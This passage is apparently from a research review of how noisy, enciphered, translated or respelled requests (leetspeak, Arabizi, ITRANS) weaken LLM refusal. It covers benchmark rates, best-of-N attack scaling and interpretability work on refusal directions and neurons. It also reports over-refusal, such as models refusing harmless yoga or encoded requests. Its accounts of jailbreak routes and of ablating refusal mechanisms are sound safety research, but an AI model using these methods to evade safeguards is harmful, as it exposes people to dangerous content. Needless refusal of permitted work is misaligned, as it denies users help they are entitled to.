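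| Model | Original wording | Writing styles | Persuasion | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0 | 19.3 | 17.0 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 45.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 47.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6 | 39.0 | 88.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.1 | 24.1 | 82.8 | 1.4 |

The writing styles barely changed the results for the three commercial models, while persuasion more than doubled the rate for both Claude models. Qwen2.5 1.5B, the smallest model in the table, was much more sensitive to writing style. But these averages combine misspellings with five other styles, so misspelling alone could have a larger effect than they show, or no effect. GPT-5.5, for instance, fulfilled 26.1% of requests in slang, well above its average across writing styles.

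Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, found a similar spread for Qwen3.5-27B, a larger open model. It complied with 17.1% of requests in their original wording, 21.8% in slang and 16.1% in role play. After they fine-tuned the model on supportive refusals, its compliance fell to 0.0% on average across the rewritten styles. To check whether it was simply refusing everything, they gave it 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and it refused only 3.6% of them, down from 13.2% before fine-tuning. But its near-perfect refusal on the first benchmark did not carry over to 200 unsafe prompts worded like the harmless ones. It refused only 17.0% of these, down from 59.0% before fine-tuning.

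The low cipher scores in the table do not show that models refuse encoded requests. Latif and colleagues assumed that models would answer a cipher request in the same cipher, so they ran each reply through a decoder before judging it. The decoder turned plain English answers into nonsense, so they counted as non-compliance even if they were harmful. Models that could not read the cipher also scored low.

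The absolute scores also depend on the judge. On the requests in their original wording, GPT-5.5 scored 17.0% with SORRY-Bench's own judge and 3.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5, which applied a different standard. That difference is about six times the effect of writing style on the same model, so only scores from the same judge are comparable.

GPT-5.5's 3.4% failure rate may partly reflect safeguards other than its refusal training. OpenAI's system returned an empty reply to 54 of the 440 requests and blocked another 37, and Latif and colleagues counted all of these as safe. Excluding them raises the rate to 4.3%. The protection is the same for the user, but a separate filter may respond to noisy text differently from the model.

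Developers' safety reports can break down results by factors other than spelling. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful messages and compares them with results from longer conversations and from tests with added safety instructions. These comparisons do not isolate misspelling, so its effect on frontier models remains unclear.

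### Noise can also restore refusal

Adding noise can make a model refuse a harmful prompt that was carefully worded to avoid refusal. In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) used this effect to detect such prompts. They added noise to the vectors that the model looks up for the tokens, rather than to the text, and tried different amounts until the model refused or they reached a limit on the number of tries. The system flagged a prompt if the model refused any noisy version of it.

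Across three open models and several kinds of attack, the method detected between 52% and 100% of prompts that had previously succeeded, and wrongly flagged at most 2% of ordinary instructions. Lin and colleagues argue that prompts that evade refusal are rare and isolated, so the model usually refuses a slightly different prompt. This reasoning applies to prompts already tuned to succeed, and doesn't imply that typos in a plainly worded request would make refusal more likely.

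As Lin and colleagues increased the strength of the noise, the model alternated between refusing and answering as before, until very strong noise produced gibberish. The model's response to one noisy version of a prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict its response to a slightly different version.

Random changes to the characters themselves had a weaker effect and did more harm to the model's ability. SmoothLLM, one of the defences that Lin and colleagues used for comparison, makes such changes. On Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the success rates of five attacks by 6 to 31 percentage points, but it also cut the model's accuracy on a test of following ordinary instructions from 61.6% to 31.3%. Some of the attacks may therefore have failed because the model didn't understand the request, rather than because it refused.

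In Maddula's results, noise changed responses in both directions for requests that nobody had tuned. With look-alike letters, 82 of the 343 harmful replies to clean requests became safe, while 46 responses changed toward harmful compliance. Gemma 2 9B misread only 9 of 300 leetspeak requests, yet its harmful replies fell from 36 to 7, so it must have become more cautious with text it could read. In the experiment by David and colleagues, ordinary typos also changed refusals in both directions. A net rate can stay flat while many individual requests change outcome, so a thorough study would report the changes in each direction.

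### One try and many tries

Studies also differ in how many tries they allow. If each try has probability p of producing harmful compliance, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one harmful reply in n tries is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent try has a 2% chance of getting past refusal, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18% over 10 tries and 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% over 100. The same model, behaving the same way, could therefore score 2% in a study that counts single tries and 87% in one that allows 100. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) found that attack success keeps rising as the number of randomly varied attempts grows.

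The formula assumes that refusal has the same 2% chance of failing on every request. At the other extreme, refusal might fail on every try for 2% of requests and never for the rest, so the failure rate would be 2% whether each request was tried once or 100 times. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Because a 2% single-try rate could mean anything from 2% to 87% over 100 tries, researchers have to measure the many-try rate directly.

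The formula can be far off for repeated attempts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. These attacks adapted to the model's responses and did not test misspellings. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The first prediction is fairly close to the reported rate, but the second is much too high, presumably because some tasks were far harder to attack than others.

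Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. In Mu's first set of replies, even the best judge marked 5.8% of the unsuccessful ones as successes. If a model refused or misread all 100 noisy versions of a request, and the judge's errors were independent at that rate, the chance of at least one false success would be 1 − 0.942¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Errors on plain refusals are probably rarer, but a result based on many tries is hard to trust unless a person has read the replies that the judge marked as harmful.

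## Where in the network is refusal computed?

A chat model produces a refusal in roughly four steps. It combines tokens into words, detects that the request is harmful, builds up a tendency to refuse in the residual stream at the end of the prompt, and gives a high score to an opening such as "I'm sorry". Noise could interrupt any of these steps.

The end of the prompt matters because the model processes marker tokens between the user's last word and its reply, and at each one attention can draw on the whole request. These markers are part of the *chat template*, a fixed set of tokens that chat software wraps around each message to separate the user's turn from the model's.

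### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the tendency to refuse at these marker tokens. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual-stream vectors for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

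r = (mean vector for harmful instructions) − (mean vector for harmless instructions)

Each combination of layer and marker token gives a different r. The chosen r was the one that changed refusal most effectively on a separate set of instructions while changing little else.

To remove this direction from the model, they scaled r to length 1, which gives r̂, and subtracted from every residual-stream vector x its component along r̂:

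x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The dot product r̂ · x measures how far x extends along the direction r̂. In two dimensions, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), the dot product is 3, so x′ = (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). The new vector has no component along r̂, and its component at right angles to r̂ is unchanged.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction r removed at every layer and position, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe replies. Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

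Removing the direction barely affected most other abilities. Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% of grade-school mathematics problems without it and 91.2% with it. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the largest model in each family lost 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that some of its topics, such as conspiracy theories, are close to ones models refuse to discuss.

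The experiment shows that the direction controls refusal, but Arditi and colleagues point out that it could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the comparison could not separate harm from refusal. The difference matters for noisy text because a weak signal along this direction could mean either that the model failed to detect the harm or that it detected the harm but did not refuse.

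### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that models accepted and harmless requests that they refused. The vectors for accepted harmful requests resembled those for refused harmful requests at the last token of the user's instruction, but resembled those for accepted harmless requests at the last token of the whole prompt. The vectors had shifted from grouping by harmfulness to grouping by whether the model would refuse, over the few marker tokens between those positions. Models also refused much less often when these markers were missing, which suggests that refusal partly forms there.

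Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either direction to a harmless request can make the model refuse, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

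This is good evidence that the directions differ. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm, because "No" is itself a refusal word and the direction may only have made that word more likely. When discussing the work, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction mainly elicits words that express refusal, which may differ from deciding not to help.

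The effect of the harmfulness direction also varies between models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's judgements. An initial result for Llama 3.1 8B disappeared in a stricter test that included random directions as a control. In the paper's tests of four models, refusal depended on harm specifically in two and on moral content more broadly in one, while the result for the fourth was unclear.

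A probe that seems to detect harm might only be detecting alarming words, in which case a typo could easily break it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests for this with harmful and harmless prompts matched for wording. A probe that used only surface features scored 0.54 on them, where 0.5 is chance. A probe on the internal state of Falcon-Mamba 7B still separated the two groups. Falcon-Mamba does not use the transformer design described so far, but the result shows that a language model can represent more about harm than whether suspicious words are present.

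If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, a change to the prompt could weaken either one. *HARC* (2026) finds a direction for each in five model families and reports that different kinds of jailbreak prompts suppress different directions. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts reduced the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. They also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

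### From a harm signal to a refusal signal

The harmfulness of a request becomes readable early in the network, while most of the push toward refusal comes late. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) traced both in 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Each pair was a base model, which had only been pretrained, and its fine-tuned chat version.

They measured harm recognition by training linear probes on the updates that attention and the feed-forward step add to the residual stream. They measured the tendency to refuse by converting the residual stream into token scores partway through the network, as if the model had to reply at once. They then compared the scores of refusal words with those of compliant words before and after each update.

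In all 36 models, probes separated harmful from harmless requests better using attention updates than feed-forward updates, especially in the early layers. In all 18 chat models, feed-forward updates did more than attention updates to push the model toward refusal words on harmful requests relative to harmless ones. Weng and colleagues then altered early attention outputs, which shifted the final refusal score. Resetting the later feed-forward updates to their original values removed much of this shift, while resetting the later attention updates had a much smaller effect.

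Fine-tuning mostly changed the link between recognizing harm and refusing. Probes could already detect harm in the base models, and fine-tuning did not make it consistently easier to detect. The feed-forward layers' push toward refusal grew in every pair of base and chat models. The last quarter of the layers supplied 23% of that push in the median base model, compared with 64% in the median chat model. If recognition of harm comes from pretraining and its link to refusal comes from later training, the two could cover different ranges of text, as mismatched generalization predicts. These measurements used ordinary text, so they do not test whether that happens.

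How much attention and the feed-forward step each contribute to refusal is less settled. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) measures how closely each component's output aligns with the refusal direction. Feed-forward outputs pointed toward refusal about equally for harmful and harmless prompts, while several parts of attention did so mainly for harmful ones. This suggests that feed-forward layers always push toward refusal and attention adjusts the total. The two papers use different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. For example, alignment does not depend on the size of an update, but the change in word scores does.

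Models that repeat the same layers several times provide another way to separate recognition of harm from refusal, because researchers can stop them early. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) describes one such model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. After one pass through the layers, the model kept 96% of its ability to detect harm, as measured by a probe, but only 16% of its refusal gap, the paper's measure of refusal. After two passes, harm detection was intact and the refusal gap had risen to 78%. The model therefore needs more computation to refuse a harmful request than to detect the harm.

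Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, seem to delay refusal further. In six Qwen models, Weng and colleagues could detect harm throughout the reasoning, but the feed-forward layers pushed only weakly toward refusal until just before the visible answer, when the push grew sharply. For these models, the important position is the start of the answer rather than the end of the prompt.

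Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar delay in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. When they added the model's harm direction at a middle layer in a single run through the network, the scores of refusal words rose at first, but the effect disappeared before the output. When they added the direction again for every token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously complied with, and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same length produced refusals about 13% of the time.

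### More than one direction

The single refusal direction is a useful simplification, but other directions can control refusal too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole sets of directions with the same effect. They looked for a few basis directions b₁, b₂, … at right angles to one another, such that any mixture

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … (with no λ below zero)

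would also control refusal. Such a set forms a cone. They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and removing them from the model, and found working cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tried.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use the same direction when they decline for different reasons. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories. Some categories involved safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes, and others involved requests with missing information or tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they were partly aligned.

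Adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. As the researchers increased the strength of the added direction, three models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the replies. For example, adding a direction taken from requests that treat the model as a person led to replies stressing that it was not human.

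Removing the safety direction stopped most safety refusals, but the models still declined 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 categories eliminated 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core, with additional features for particular topics and styles. A study of noisy text that tracks only one direction could therefore miss part of the change in refusal.

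### The score gap at the first token

In the last step of the chain, the model gives every possible first token a score. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, reduced the choice between refusing and complying to a single number:

gap = (average score of refusal openings) − (average score of compliant openings)

The gap is the model's score for refusal openings, such as "Sorry", minus its score for compliant openings, such as "Sure". A positive gap predicts a refusal, and the sign of the gap matched the model's response for 94% to 100% of harmful requests in three model families.

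Liu and colleagues used letter swaps as a diagnostic tool, to find out which parts of the network produce the gap. A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of *neurons*, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. They ran each harmful request twice, once as written and once with neighbouring letters swapped in its key words, and scored every neuron:

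importance = (its push toward refusal openings, per unit of activity) × (change in its activity after the swap)

A neuron gets a large score, positive or negative, only if it affects the gap and responds to the swap. In Qwen3-4B, the 50 highest-ranking neurons were in the last seven of 36 layers and made up 0.014% of the model's neurons. Switching them off reduced the gap by 64% on the 16 requests used to find them and by 57% on 200 new ones. Switching off 50 random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect.

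The large drop in the gap rarely led to harmful help. Liu and colleagues switched off the 50 neurons and gave the model 520 harmful requests. The format of the reply changed in 80% of cases, but they counted only three replies as harmful compliance, and all three included disclaimers. In 57% of cases, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning, such as that the act was illegal and unethical. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control stock refusal phrases, and that the model's knowledge of harm lies elsewhere and is much harder to remove.

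That conclusion is less secure because another 18% of replies became "unclear", and some of these began to write the requested article or story before changing course. A smaller test in the same paper also weakens it, since the model went from refusal to compliance on 12 of 14 requests. However, that test capped replies at 60 tokens and apparently used a looser standard than harmful compliance, so the two results are not directly comparable.

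The *restoration test* is the most relevant to noise. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the requests with swapped letters but set the 50 neurons to the activity they had shown for the clean versions. This restored 107.7% of the original gap, so the letter swaps seem to affect the first-token scores almost entirely through these late neurons. The test is somewhat circular, because the researchers had chosen the neurons partly for their response to the same swaps. However, they also selected 50 neurons using each of two other kinds of change, one of which was blanking out the key words, and any two of the three sets shared 31 to 36 neurons.

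The strength of this bottleneck varies across model families. Switching off the top 50 neurons reduced the gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in both Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but had no effect in Gemma 2 9B. According to the paper, this is because Gemma 2 has an extra normalization step that rescales each layer's updates before they enter the residual stream. A few late neurons might therefore explain lost refusals in Qwen but not in Gemma 2.

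Fine-tuning may not have created these neurons. When Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 7B before and after fine-tuning, all the weight changes above their detection threshold were in attention. They suggest that fine-tuning changes attention so that it routes harm information to neurons that already exist. This is compatible with the stronger feed-forward push that Weng and colleagues measured, because a change in attention can alter a feed-forward layer's input, and therefore its output, even if the layer's own weights stay the same.

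### Evidence from low-resource languages

Models can register harm in a translated request and still not refuse it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages, which they grouped by share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most text, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in the six with the least, which included Swahili, Amharic and Khmer. They refused about 10% of harmless requests in those six languages.

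To check whether the models still registered the harm, Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction v from the ten high-resource languages. They then gave each request a score based on its residual-stream vector h:

harm score = h · v

In most of the low-resource languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, so the models still distinguished the two. But the scores of harmful requests had shifted downward, which left fewer of them in the range where the models usually refuse.

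To correct for this shift, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal vectors and adjusted its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. If the classifier judged a request harmful, they added the harmfulness direction while the model wrote its reply. Otherwise, they removed it. In the six low-resource languages, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusal of harmless ones from about 10% to 12.7%.

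The table shows how results differed between models. Selectivity is the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless requests refused, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource (%) | Harmful requests refused, low-resource (%) | Selectivity before | Selectivity, no target-language examples | Selectivity, 64 target-language examples |
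|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

A stronger harm signal did not always produce a refusal. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures occurred because the classifier had labeled a harmful request harmless. In Qwen, 68% occurred even though the classifier had labeled the request correctly and the researchers had added the direction. The clearest case was Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier identified 83.6% of harmful requests but the model still failed to refuse most of them.

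Poor comprehension could explain some of these failures. On four-choice general-knowledge questions in four of the six languages, the unmodified models scored 23% to 35%, when guessing would give 25%. A model can apparently detect that a request is about something harmful without understanding it well enough to help. Aziz and colleagues scored replies only as refusals or non-refusals, so their results do not show how many non-refusals were usable answers. The requests were also machine translations. In a check of 600 replies, people agreed with the automatic judge 92.5% of the time, and most of its errors were non-refusals labelled as refusals.

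Kompella and Mahajan found a similar gap in Sarvam-30B. Halfway through the network, the model's harm direction in English had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with its harm directions in five Indian languages, so recognition of harm was largely shared. Each layer of this model contains 128 alternative feed-forward modules, called *experts*, and sends each token through only a few. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan identified the ten experts whose use was most closely associated with harm. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language in the middle of the network, but at most two in the last layer. They suggest that refusal can fail in one language because requests in that language go to different experts.

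These studies make it plausible that noise also weakens refusal while leaving the harm signal intact, but translated and noisy requests differ in ways that could matter. The words in a translated request are spelled correctly and appeared in pretraining, if rarely, whereas the model has to repair misspelled words in its early layers before it can detect any harm. If the repair fails, the failure occurs at an earlier step than in the translation studies. On the other hand, a lightly misspelled English request keeps most of its familiar words, and those may be enough to trigger refusal.

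The harm score can help distinguish these cases. If noisy text behaves like a low-resource language, noisy harmful requests should still score above noisy harmless ones, even if both score lower than their clean versions. If the model failed to read the noisy requests, harmful and harmless ones should score about the same.

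## Can a model recover a request's meaning and still not act on it?

Small open models can often identify what a respelled harmful request means when tested on it, yet respond to the request with text about something else. Bin Safi tested the same models on both tasks to settle a dispute about why refusal disappears when a request changes script.

### Three accounts of the lost refusals

One account is that safety training ties refusal to particular scripts, so the model can read a respelled request but hasn't learned to refuse it. This is mismatched generalization applied to writing systems. Jamil and Rafi (2026) lean toward this account in *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*. They found that seven models became worse at detecting dangers such as threats and suicidal thinking when messages were in romanized or mixed-language Urdu. Reasoning models did better,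 which Jamil and Rafi take as a sign that the gap lies in alignment rather than ability. If this account is right, models should answer respelled requests on topic and often harmfully, and safety training in more scripts should help them refuse.

Another account is that the model doesn't understand the request. Malik and colleagues argue this for languages that models handle badly. They compared two weak multilingual models with Qwen3-VL, whose developers used multilingual data at every stage of training. PALO, one of the weak models, gave unsafe replies to only 6% of harmful text requests in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, but to 24–33% in its strongest languages. Qwen3-VL showed the opposite pattern, with 3% in English and 16% in Bengali. If this account is right, models should do badly in direct tests of comprehension, and most of their replies should be off topic.

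Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, propose that the refusal mechanism is intact but isn't triggered. They translated 385 harmful requests into 18 languages and tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Except in the languages with the least training text, probes could still separate harmful from harmless requests, much as Aziz and colleagues found. But the residual-stream vectors often had too small a component along the English refusal direction to produce a refusal. If respelling works the same way, models should refuse again once the text is in a familiar form, and any refusals of respelled requests should depend on the usual refusal direction.

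For romanized text, however, Ifebi and colleagues propose an explanation closer to a comprehension failure, in which romanization destroys the harm signal before it can reach the refusal mechanism. Their probe results don't test this claim because they come from plain translations. Their success rates don't test it either, because the researchers counted every coherent reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. Their coherence filter checked a reply's language, length and characters, but not its subject, so fluent off-topic text also counted as a success. By that standard, romanized Korean succeeded 99% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B.

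### Three respellings

Bin Safi prepared 200 harmful requests in six forms each: Arabic in Arabic script and in Arabizi, Hindi in Devanagari and in ITRANS, and English in normal spelling and in leetspeak. Each pair helps rule out a different explanation.

Arabizi is the most realistic of the three respellings, but it has no standard form, so a model's results may depend on how much Arabizi its training data contained. ITRANS avoids this variation in spelling because it uses a fixed mapping. Leetspeak is still English, so poor knowledge of the language can't explain why a model fails to refuse a request written in it.

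The ten models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters. They refused 78% to 99% of the requests in their ordinary form. When the requests were respelled, refusal rates ranged from 4% for Gemma 2 2B on Arabizi to 89% for Gemma 2 9B on leetspeak.

### Testing recovery without a reply

Researchers often infer that a model understood a request because it refused or gave an on-topic answer. That inference is circular when the question is whether models refuse what they understand. Bin Safi therefore used two tests in which the model never replies to the request.

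One was a multiple-choice test with four candidate meanings. For a harmless request such as "ma hiya 3asimat faransa?", the options might be Arabic questions about the capital of France, the capital of Spain, the largest city in France and the president of France.

Several controls made the test harder to pass by accident:

- The wrong options were the requests with the most words in common with the right one, so a single familiar word was rarely enough.
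- Each of the 50 requests in the test appeared four times, with the right answer in a different position each time. Small models can favour or avoid a letter regardless of content. Gemma 3 1B, for example, chose B only twice in 180 questions.
- In a separate check, one option was an exact copy of the text above it. If a model scored 90% or less on this check, its results for that respelling didn't count. This excluded 6 of the 18 combinations of model and respelling.

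In ten of the remaining twelve combinations, the models chose the right meaning more than 76% of the time. Both exceptions involved Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 42% on Arabizi and 55.5% on ITRANS.

A model could still pass by matching sounds, since "faransa" and its Arabic equivalent share most of their consonants. Bin Safi therefore repeated the test with the options in English, and scores fell to between 47% and 75.5%. Some of those correct answers were also lucky guesses. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses evenly among the four options otherwise, then

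score = k + (1 − k) / 4, so k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

The table shows the scores with English options after this correction. "Addressed" is the percentage of the same 50 requests that the model refused or answered on topic when it received them as ordinary prompts.

| Model | Arabizi: score | Arabizi: corrected | Arabizi: addressed | ITRANS: score | ITRANS: corrected | ITRANS: addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
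| Qwen3-4B | 56.5 | 42 | 4 | 68.5 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.0 | 51 | 10 | 75.5 | 67 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 51 | 16 | 70.5 | 61 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0 | 41 | 32 | 61.5 | 49 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 34 | 20 | 47.0 | 29 | 32 |

Even after the correction, the three Qwen models recovered far more requests than they addressed. The gap was small for Gemma 3 4B and disappeared for Llama 3.1 8B on ITRANS. The corrected figures may still overstate recovery, because a model that recognizes one word can rule out some options without understanding the request.

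In the other test, the model converted ITRANS back into Devanagari, and Bin Safi compared the result with the correct text. Five of six models succeeded on at least 97.5% of requests, but a conversion needed a character similarity of only 0.5 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, to count as a success. Those five models' average similarity ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. A model can also convert letters without understanding the text. Gemma 2 2B met the standard on every request but addressed only 6% of ITRANS requests in ordinary use.

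### What happened to the requests that models could recover

The contrast is sharpest for Qwen3-4B on Arabizi, with 78.5% recovery and 5% refusal. Bin Safi also compared recovery and refusal request by request, counting a request as recovered if the model chose the right meaning in at least three of the four positions. Models refused 18.0% of the 440 recovered requests and 8.1% of the other 160. Recovered requests were about twice as likely to be refused, but models still did not refuse 82% of them. The three Qwen models supplied 373 of the 440 recovered requests, so the 82% mostly describes one model family. Gemma 3 4B refused 38% of the 39 requests it recovered.

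Off-topic text replaced most of the lost refusals. It made up 64.2% of replies for Arabizi, 57.5% for ITRANS and 51.8% for leetspeak, but at most 1.4% for any of the ordinary forms. On-topic answers rose slightly for ITRANS, from 5.8% in Devanagari to 8.7%. They fell from 5.6% in Arabic script to 5.0% in Arabizi, and from 2.0% in ordinary English to 0.4% in leetspeak.

Only 1.0% of all replies contained specific, usable harmful content, and the rate was at most 4.5% for any combination of model and respelling. Replies were limited to 96 tokens, but a limit of 256 tokens gave a similar rate, with such content in 11 of 750 replies to respelled requests (1.5%). Maddula likewise found much misreading and little harmful compliance when requests were written in leetspeak. These results count against the idea that the models read respelled requests normally and just fail to refuse them, since that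 should have produced many more harmful answers.

The exact proportions are less certain than the overall pattern. When a second model judged whether a sample of replies addressed the requests, it agreed with the first judging model only 77% of the time for Arabizi and 75% for ITRANS.

### Recovery on demand and ordinary reading

A model that replies about an unrelated subject probably wasn't using the request's meaning when it wrote the reply. Bin Safi accepts this, and concludes that the models can recover the meaning on demand but fail to do so during normal generation. So the disagreement with Malik and colleagues is narrower than it first appears. Bin Safi's tests show that the models have some ability to understand the text, but the off-topic replies suggest that they often don't use that ability.

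Bin Safi also found that, across the ten models, those that addressed a larger share of harmless Arabizi requests tended to refuse a larger share of harmful ones (a correlation of 0.96). Ten models are a small sample, but this result also suggests that refusal depends on how well a model reads Arabizi in ordinary use.

The multiple-choice test is easier than ordinary reading because the prompt names the script, tells the model to look for a meaning and includes the right answer. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much including the answer can matter. They gave models definitions and asked for the word. When the right word was "unilateralism", Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, yet it picked "unilateralism" from four options whatever their order. Across six models, English words that a model could recognize but not produce outnumbered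 those it could neither recognize nor produce by 11 to 1.

Recognizing a word doesn't prove that a model has stored it. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right answer with a wrong word that also fitted the definition, models chose it 28% to 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They chose the right word far more often when it was available, so inference from the definition explains only part of their success. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) reports a similar gap for Chinese coinages, which models can often describe without being able to restore the original form.

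Refusal is also an unreliable sign that a model has understood a request. In Bin Safi's data, Gemma 3 1B refused 59% of ITRANS requests, though it could convert only 22.5% of them even by the lenient standard. It probably refused some requests it couldn't read.

Models can also refuse text they can read, whether or not it is harmful. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four models harmful and harmless requests on matching topics. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. When the requests were written in look-alike letters and the model was told in the prompt that the text was encoded, it refused 99% of both. The model could decode this kind of text, so a failure to read doesn't explain the result. Qwen2.5 7B stayed more selective, refusing 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones.

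### Decoding first, then answering

If models lose refusals because they don't work out the meaning during an ordinary reply, making them do so first should help. Bin Safi tested this with five models and 50 harmful requests in each respelling. The model first rewrote the request in its native script (ordinary English for leetspeak). Bin Safi then sent the model's own version back to it as the request. The native-script original gave an upper limit, and the result for each model was

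share of the gap closed = (refusal after decoding − refusal when respelled) / (refusal in native script − refusal when respelled)

Gemma 3 4B, for example, refused 34% of ITRANS requests as sent, 86% after decoding them and 100% when they were written in Devanagari. Decoding closed 52 points of that 66-point gap, or 79%, the best result in the experiment. With decoding, refusal rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and respelling, stayed the same in one and fell in three.

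On average across the five models, most of the benefit came from ITRANS. Similarity measures how closely the model's decoding matches the correct text, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Respelling | Refused as sent (%) | Refused after decoding (%) | Refused in native script (%) | Similarity of decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITRANS | 33.2 | 67.2 | 92.8 | 0.90 |
| Leetspeak | 51.2 | 58.8 | 98.8 | 0.78 |
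| Arabizi | 21.6 | 24.4 | 93.2 | 0.65 |

The method worked better where models decoded more accurately. Across the 15 combinations, the share of the gap closed correlated at 0.62 with decoding similarity. If a model mistakenly decodes a harmful Arabizi word as a harmless Arabic one, it no longer has a reason to refuse, so it answers the harmless request. Specific harmful content stayed at or below 2% after decoding Arabizi.

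Qwen3-4B, the model with the sharpest contrast between recovering meaning and refusing, did not benefit from converting Arabizi requests itself. Its refusals fell from three of 50 requests (6%) to none. It could usually choose the right meaning from a list, but its own conversions were too inaccurate to restore refusal. Llama 3.2 3B decoded leetspeak so badly that its refusal rate fell from 74% to 42%.

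The ITRANS result is good evidence that these models can still refuse once the meaning is in a familiar form, but it doesn't show why they failed to refuse before. Converting the text to Devanagari makes it easier to read, but also puts it in a script that safety training may have covered. Refusal would improve whether the models had trouble reading the original text or had learned to refuse only in certain scripts. The off-topic replies are better evidence that the models had trouble reading it.

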